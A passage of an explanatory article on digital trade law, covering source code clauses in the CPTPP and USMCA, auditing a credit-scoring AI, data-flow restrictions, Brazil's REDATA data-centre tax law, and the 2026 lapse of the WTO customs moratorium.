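Guglya and Maciel concluded that TRIPS would not prevent such requests, as long as the country offered a remedy for misuse of the code, but that the new clauses "could severely constrain" them.

They were also concerned about technology transfer. WTO rules on investment still let a government ask a foreign investor to share technology with local firms, but that permission loses much of its value if the technology is mostly software and the government cannot ask for the code. Supporters of the clauses want this result. The United States had accused China of forcing foreign companies to hand over technology, and in 2018 it condemned the practice jointly with the EU and Japan. Better drafting cannot settle this dispute, which is about whether governments should keep the power to ask for technology.

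The wording of these clauses matters more for regulators, who mostly need to inspect code and don't want to pass it on. Most clauses apply only to mass-market software. Common exceptions cover critical infrastructure, military purchases, patent applications, safety and security requirements, and remedies for breaches of competition law. Some agreements also have a general exception for legitimate public policy, provided the government does not use it for arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism. Guglya and Maciel found that none of the WTO proposals covered every case where a government might need an exception.

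### Auditing a credit-scoring system

A regulator could get stuck if, for example, Canadian banks used a foreign company's AI system to score loan applicants and the regulator suspected that the system marked down people from certain neighbourhoods.

The regulator can start without the source code, by making up pairs of applications with the same income, debts and repayment history but different postcodes and running them through the system. If applicants from one district score 40 points lower on average, that is good evidence of a problem. No source code clause forbids this test, but the result does not show whether a programmer wrote a rule about postcodes or the system learned the pattern from old lending decisions. To find out, the regulator asks for the source code.

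If the company is American, the USMCA applies. Its ban is wider than the CPTPP's because it covers algorithms as well as source code. But regulators and courts can still demand either one for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", provided they protect it from unauthorised disclosure. The regulator has a suspicion and a test result to investigate, so it should get the code.

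If the company is Japanese, the CPTPP applies and has no such exception. The regulator could argue that software adapted for banks is not mass-market, or that a request during an investigation is not a condition of sale. The second argument is weaker if the company refuses and the regulator then bans the system. The regulator could also invoke a general exception, but Japan might dispute that. Guglya and Maciel warned that governments had almost never succeeded when relying on the exceptions in the WTO's agreement on services.

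Now suppose Canada passes a law requiring every software company to submit its code before banks can use its system. This is plainly a condition of use. Even under the USMCA, Canada would have to argue that a routine check of every product counts as a "specific" inspection or examination. Source code clauses are therefore most likely to block regulators who want to prevent harm before a product is in use. Guglya and Maciel also pointed out that overlapping agreements create a patchwork. In this example, the same regulator has different powers depending on where the software company comes from.

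AI makes the outcome less certain. A trained system's behaviour depends heavily on numbers learned from data rather than written by programmers, and it is unclear whether a source code clause covers those numbers. The regulator might learn little from the source code about why an applicant got a low score, and might learn more from the training data and further tests.

### Trade secrets and AI oversight

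The main argument for the clauses is that software is easy to copy. A company can sue after a leak, but its rivals will keep what they learned from the code, and the company may not trust a foreign court to help. The Asian Trade Centre describes the clauses in the CPTPP and the USMCA as safeguards for developers' rights. A small developer with one valuable program might reasonably stay out of a market where officials could demand its code and pass it to a local competitor.

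Critics answer that the clauses also protect companies from legitimate inspection. Kristina Irion argues in *Algorithms Off-limits* that accountability will suffer if trade law restricts access to source code. At the 2019 session, Sanya Reid Smith of the Third World Network said that WTO rules already protected the code and that the proposals could hinder developing countries' right to development. She also said that authorities could test software properly only if its code was open to the public. That goes too far, because a regulator can inspect code in confidence, as the USMCA allows.

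Confidential inspection resolves much of the concern about trade secrets, at least where companies trust the regulator to keep them secret. It also makes a broad exception for regulators fairly easy for software companies to accept. The critics' case is strongest against clauses with narrow exceptions, like the CPTPP's, and weaker against the USMCA's. Guglya and Maciel suggested that least-developed countries could justifiably seek specific exceptions, since these countries did not yet have to apply TRIPS in full and would otherwise be accepting stricter rules than TRIPS contains. They did not ask negotiators to drop the clauses.

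### The clause drops out of the WTO talks

In October 2023 the United States withdrew its support for the WTO proposals on source code, data transfers and data localisation, saying it wanted to keep policy space while it debated how to regulate technology at home. Guglya and Maciel had raised the same concern about policy space for developing countries three years earlier.

In July 2024 Australia, Japan and Singapore, which were leading the talks, published a text without a source code clause. The United States did not endorse that text either. Critics from developing countries had opposed the clause for years, but the American change of position seems to have led to its removal. The decision did not affect agreements already in force, so members of the CPTPP and the USMCA are still bound by their source code clauses.

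## Data, AI and economic security, 2025 and 2026

Maciel became Diplo's Director of Digital Trade and Economic Security sometime between 2022 and April 2026. Economic security is a state's ability to keep its economy competitive and resilient despite geopolitical risks and its dependence on other countries. A government might worry, for example, that all its banks rely on one foreign cloud company.

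At Brazil's Internet Forum, which CGI.br hosted in May 2025, she received the "Destaques em Governança da Internet no Brasil" (Highlights in Internet Governance in Brazil) award for her work on Brazilian digital policy. According to Digital Watch, she spoke there about principles for regulating online platforms. She also discussed how states and other groups could jointly manage cloud infrastructure and defend digital sovereignty, meaning a country's control over the digital systems it depends on.

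### From open markets to state power

Two months later Maciel gave a lecture on why digital sovereignty had once been "a taboo expression". Her slides in *Contemporary Trends in Digital (Trade) Governance and Rulemaking* (Maciel, 2025) start with a problem from the 1990s, when capital and the commercial internet crossed national borders but laws did not. Governments responded by removing barriers to the movement of goods, capital and technology.

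She described three foundations of the resulting digital economy. The technical one dates from 1983, when TCP/IP, a common set of rules for exchanging data, became mandatory on the internet. The diplomatic one is the process that followed the World Summit on the Information Society, including the IGF. The third is trade negotiation, which opened markets first at the WTO and later through free trade agreements, many based on an American template. In 2002 the US government told its negotiators to remove and prevent trade barriers, and technology and entertainment companies lobbied for strong intellectual property rules and little government interference.

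People gained a global internet and more choice, and companies gained access to foreign markets, but governments lost policy space. Trade agreements must have caused most of that loss, because the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) cannot make binding decisions.

Maciel thought this order was giving way to one in which governments put the state first to strengthen it against rivals rather than to protect vulnerable people. Since 2020 governments had been rapidly regulating data, competition and online content, and some were competing to subsidise semiconductor factories. Development aid, which had helped poorer countries attract foreign investment in digital industries, was also shrinking.

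### Why governments restrict data flows

Maciel developed these ideas in *Data and Digital Trade Law* (2026), a report for the International Institute for Sustainable Development, a think tank based in Canada. Maciel points out that people can reuse data without using it up, and that combining data sets often creates extra value. Both are reasons to share data. But companies can keep their data to themselves, and only those with enough computing power can do much with it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together receive 65% of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure.

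She gives six reasons why governments restrict the movement of data across borders:

- **Privacy:** personal data should have similar protection wherever it goes.
- **Enforcement:** tax inspectors, auditors and the police may need records that a company keeps abroad. Some governments also use this reason to extend censorship.
- **Cybersecurity:** a government may block transfers to places it considers insecure.
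- **National security:** it may want to keep military and other sensitive information from foreign states.
- **Economic security:** it may fear industrial espionage, or that rivals will use its data to catch up.
- **Industrial policy:** it may want local companies to build products from local data.

The two security reasons are becoming hard to separate, and governments increasingly apply them to vaguely defined "important" or "critical" data. Maciel connects this with securitisation, the subject of her doctoral research. She also thinks competition with strategic rivals partly explains why the United States stopped supporting data rules at the WTO in 2023.

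### Transfer limits and data localisation

Maciel distinguishes four levels of restriction on sending data abroad. Suppose a clinic wants to send patients' scans to a foreign company for AI analysis. In a country with no limits, the clinic can simply send them. This is not ideal even for trade, because foreign companies may hesitate to send their own data to a country without privacy laws. With private safeguards, the clinic and the company sign a standard contract and answer for any breach afterwards. With public safeguards, an authority has to approve the transfer beforehand, often by deciding that the other country's laws are good enough. At the strictest level, transfers are forbidden unless the authority makes an exception for that case.

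Data localisation is a legal requirement to store or process data inside the country, and it varies in strictness. The mildest version requires a local copy, typically of tax or accounting records, but lets the company send the data anywhere. A stricter version requires local storage and processing but allows transfers that meet set conditions. The strictest also bans transfers, with individual exceptions. Maciel lists Russian, Chinese and American rules as examples of local storage by default. The American rule seems a poor example, since it is aimed at "countries of concern" and does not generally require companies to keep data in the United States.

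Limits on data transfers can have much the same effect as localisation. The EU's GDPR does not require companies to store data in Europe, but its conditions for sending data abroad encouraged many technology companies to build data centres there. They often chose Ireland, partly for its low corporate taxes. A small country might not get the same result, because companies might stop serving it.

Storing data within a country does not guarantee that country control over it, because a foreign company may still have to obey its own government, wherever its servers are. The US CLOUD Act, for example, requires companies to give the authorities access to data but does not dictate where companies store it. Maciel notes that this approach restricts trade less than requiring local storage does, but can intrude on other countries' sovereignty.

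### The rules in trade agreements

By September 2025, 74 of the 477 trade agreements in a University of Lucerne database had provisions on cross-border data flows, and 44 had rules on data localisation. Maciel's slides for her March 2026 webinar, *Shaping the Global Data Economy*, repeat these figures from the same database. Privacy provisions are more common, appearing in 158 agreements. The first binding rule on data flows was in a 2014 agreement between Mexico and Panama, so the totals are probably low because many agreements in the database are older.

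A typical clause requires governments to let companies transfer data across borders for their business. A second clause usually bars governments from making companies use local computing facilities as a condition of doing business. The wording is fairly similar across agreements, and Maciel finds the important differences in the exceptions.

If the clinic's government banned all exports of medical scans, another member of the agreement might complain. Many agreements have a public policy exception like the one in some source code rules, and privacy would qualify. But the restriction must go no further than necessary, so a complete ban could fail that test if a standard contract would have protected patients well enough. The self-judging security exception in the Asia-Pacific RCEP agreement would give the government much more freedom, but its trading partners couldn't be sure when the government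 might use it.

Until recently, few of these rules bound the poorest countries. The African Continental Free Trade Area's Digital Trade Protocol, adopted in February 2024, may change that, because more than 30 least-developed countries could ratify it. Its data annex suggests shared regional data centres and cloud systems so that members with little infrastructure can use open data flows.

### Brazil's data centre tax scheme

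Maciel argues that hosting servers does not by itself create much value for a country. Most of the profit in digital markets comes from platforms, data, algorithms and intellectual property, which multinational companies can own from anywhere. Data centres provide work for builders and energy suppliers, but employ relatively few skilled people once running. They may also reduce a country's spending on imported computing services without changing who owns the valuable parts of the business.

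Her example is REDATA, a Brazilian scheme that offers tax breaks to companies that set up data centres. It began in September 2025 as a provisional measure to help install, expand and modernise digital infrastructure, according to Senado Federal's *Sumário Executivo de Medida Provisória* (2025). Maciel describes it as an alternative to mandatory localisation, because it attracts data centres with incentives instead of ordering companies to build them. But she sees a tension between attracting foreign investment and developing Brazil's own capacity, especially where the data is sensitive.

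The measure had expired by the time her report came out. Particle.news' *Senate Pressed to Pass Redata Tax Breaks for Data Centers* reports that it lapsed on 25 February 2026 and that its replacement stalled in the Senate. Senators passed the bill on 1 September, and it became law two weeks later, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 278, de 2026* (2026). The law suspends import tax and several other federal taxes and is also meant to encourage investment in AI, as Senado Federal's *Sancionada lei de incentivo para a instalação de data centers* (2026) explains.

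In February the bill required companies to reserve at least 10% of their capacity for the Brazilian market and invest 2% of the value of the subsidised equipment, according to Particle.news' *Chamber Fast-Tracks Redata Bill for Data Centers, Plenary Vote After Carnival*. A foreign cloud company that bought R$1 billion of subsidised servers would have to invest R$20 million. Brazilian start-ups might get faster computing, but they would pay the foreign company for it, and up to 90% of the capacity could serve customers abroad.

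Supporters see foreign customers as an advantage. Brasscom's *Pela aprovação do REDATA* (2025), a technology industry manifesto, argues that Brazil's varied energy supply could help it attract computing work from abroad. Such work could well bring in investment and export income, but it does not answer Maciel's question about who owns the software and the data.

Startupi's *Redata* (2026) reports an estimated R$5.2 billion in lost tax revenue for 2026 alone, though the actual loss is probably lower because the law only took effect in September. Startupi adds that the government still had to settle the final rules, so the law's effect depends largely on how strict the conditions are. Maciel's report lists a forthcoming article, written with Fabio Morosini and Lucas Tasquetto, on Brazil's turn to industrial policy and competition law.

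### Six problems for developing countries

Digitally deliverable services, such as software and online consulting, make up 56% of services exports worldwide but only about 16% in the least-developed countries. Maciel identifies six problems behind such gaps and offers options rather than firm recommendations for each.

| Problem | Her suggestion |
|---|---|
| Poorer countries supply raw data and buy back the services that foreign companies make from it. | Coordinate trade, investment, competition and industrial policy, and find the stages of data processing where the country can realistically earn money. |
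| Advanced economies write the standard clauses. | Work through regional groups that can share experts and draft their own clauses. |
| Countries need both open markets and freedom to regulate. | Negotiate specific exceptions to data rules for development purposes. |
| Governments accept obligations they lack the staff or money to carry out. | Tie obligations to binding promises of funding, training and realistic deadlines. |
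| Trade and investment agreements limit older ways of obtaining foreign technology. | Build local skills. Large markets may try to reopen the old routes, while smaller ones could cooperate with each other or with companies. |
| Rivalry between the United States, China and the EU disrupts trade and investment. | Find more trading partners, especially among developing countries, and give negotiators better analysis. |

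The third and fourth suggestions depend on bargaining power, and Maciel acknowledges that the least-developed countries have little of it. Her model for linking obligations to support is the Investment Facilitation for Development Agreement, which gives poorer countries technical assistance and lets them adjust their deadlines. But Digital Watch (2026) reports that India has opposed adding that agreement to the WTO's rulebook. Regional cooperation looks more practical because countries can begin it without permission from larger powers.

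The fifth problem, she argues, is that when companies can process data anywhere, they have less reason to bring advanced computing and research to poorer countries. This is harder to reconcile with her view of data centres, because if servers alone create little value, losing them should not matter much. The argument is stronger for research laboratories and skilled jobs, where local people can learn from foreign colleagues, but restrictions on data flows might not attract those.

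Morosini, Tasquetto and Maciel also updated their 2024 paper on e-commerce and data rules in Latin America for a Spanish-language version.

### What she says about AI

AI needs data, processing power and algorithms, and Maciel considers access to data the most important of the three for trade policy. Companies often train AI systems on data from several countries, so they want predictable rules for moving it. Governments increasingly treat data as a source of national power and hope to gain an early lead in AI, or at least not fall behind.

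Her own evidence suggests that processing power may be just as much of an obstacle. A country with plenty of data would still struggle to train a large model without the necessary chips. She cites UN figures from 2021 that put more than half of the world's largest data centres in the United States and China. She also warns that export controls on semiconductors and on AI model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a system behaves, could hold back developing countries.

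Some newer trade agreements mention AI directly, but mostly in clauses that encourage cooperation or only commit governments to making an effort. The binding rules that affect AI are therefore usually elsewhere in the agreement. A data flow clause may limit a government's control over where companies send training data, and a source code clause may make an AI system harder to inspect.

### Who gains from open data flows

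The best evidence for open data flows in Maciel's report is a 2025 study by the WTO and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. It estimates that if every country combined open data flows with safeguards, global exports would rise by 3.6% and global GDP by 1.77%, with GDP in lower-income economies rising by more than 4%.

These figures are evidence against the idea that open data flows simply drain poorer countries. They are less of a problem for Maciel's own position, because she wants safeguards too and rejects the choice between completely free flows and forced localisation. GDP includes the profits foreign companies make in a country, even if they later send the money home, so an economy could grow by 4% while its own companies gained much less. The estimate also assumes that all countries adopt the same balanced approach, which looks unlikely given the rivalry she describes.

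Rangel, Vipra and Wallach (2026) go further in *The Digital Trade Data Heist*, published by the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries. They argue that large technology companies used trade agreements to escape regulation they were also fighting at home. They compare three models and find that the USMCA restricts governments most broadly and has the weakest exceptions. The EU-New Zealand agreement and the rules of Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, leave governments more room to regulate.

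Their best evidence comes from the United States itself, which has restricted transfers of sensitive personal data to rival countries. California requires some medical information to be stored in the state. Recent American agreements with Malaysia and Cambodia, a clear example of the unequal bargaining Maciel describes, oblige those countries to let data flow freely but place no such obligation on the United States.

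Rangel and colleagues make a convincing case against the USMCA's data rules, but they say that only one other American agreement, with Japan, has rules as sweeping. Their criticism therefore applies less to the many agreements with broader exceptions. For those, Maciel's approach of negotiating better exceptions seems more useful than rejecting data rules altogether, provided a country has enough influence to get them.

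### The customs moratorium lapses

The WTO's moratorium on customs duties on electronic transmissions expired on 31 March 2026, after ministers meeting in Yaoundé, Cameroon, failed to agree on how long to extend it. The United States wanted a longer-term solution. According to Digital Watch, Brazil led the case for a shorter extension, arguing that AI and 3D printing were changing trade too quickly for a long commitment. A hostile Washington Examiner commentary, *Brazil’s digital power grab punishes America and helps China*, called Brazil the only country blocking a longer renewal.

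Maciel did not discuss the lapse in her April report. The lapse gives some governments more policy space, since they may now tax downloads and other electronic transmissions. But many governments have promised in other trade agreements not to do so, and no duties began automatically.

In the same month, 66 WTO members said they would go ahead with the e-commerce agreement negotiated in 2024, which bans these duties among its members. It will take effect once 45 of them formally accept it. Brazil did not endorse the text. According to an analysis published by eTrade for all, the ban is the only part of the agreement with a real impact, including on government revenue, and the agreement falls short by not including binding funding for development.
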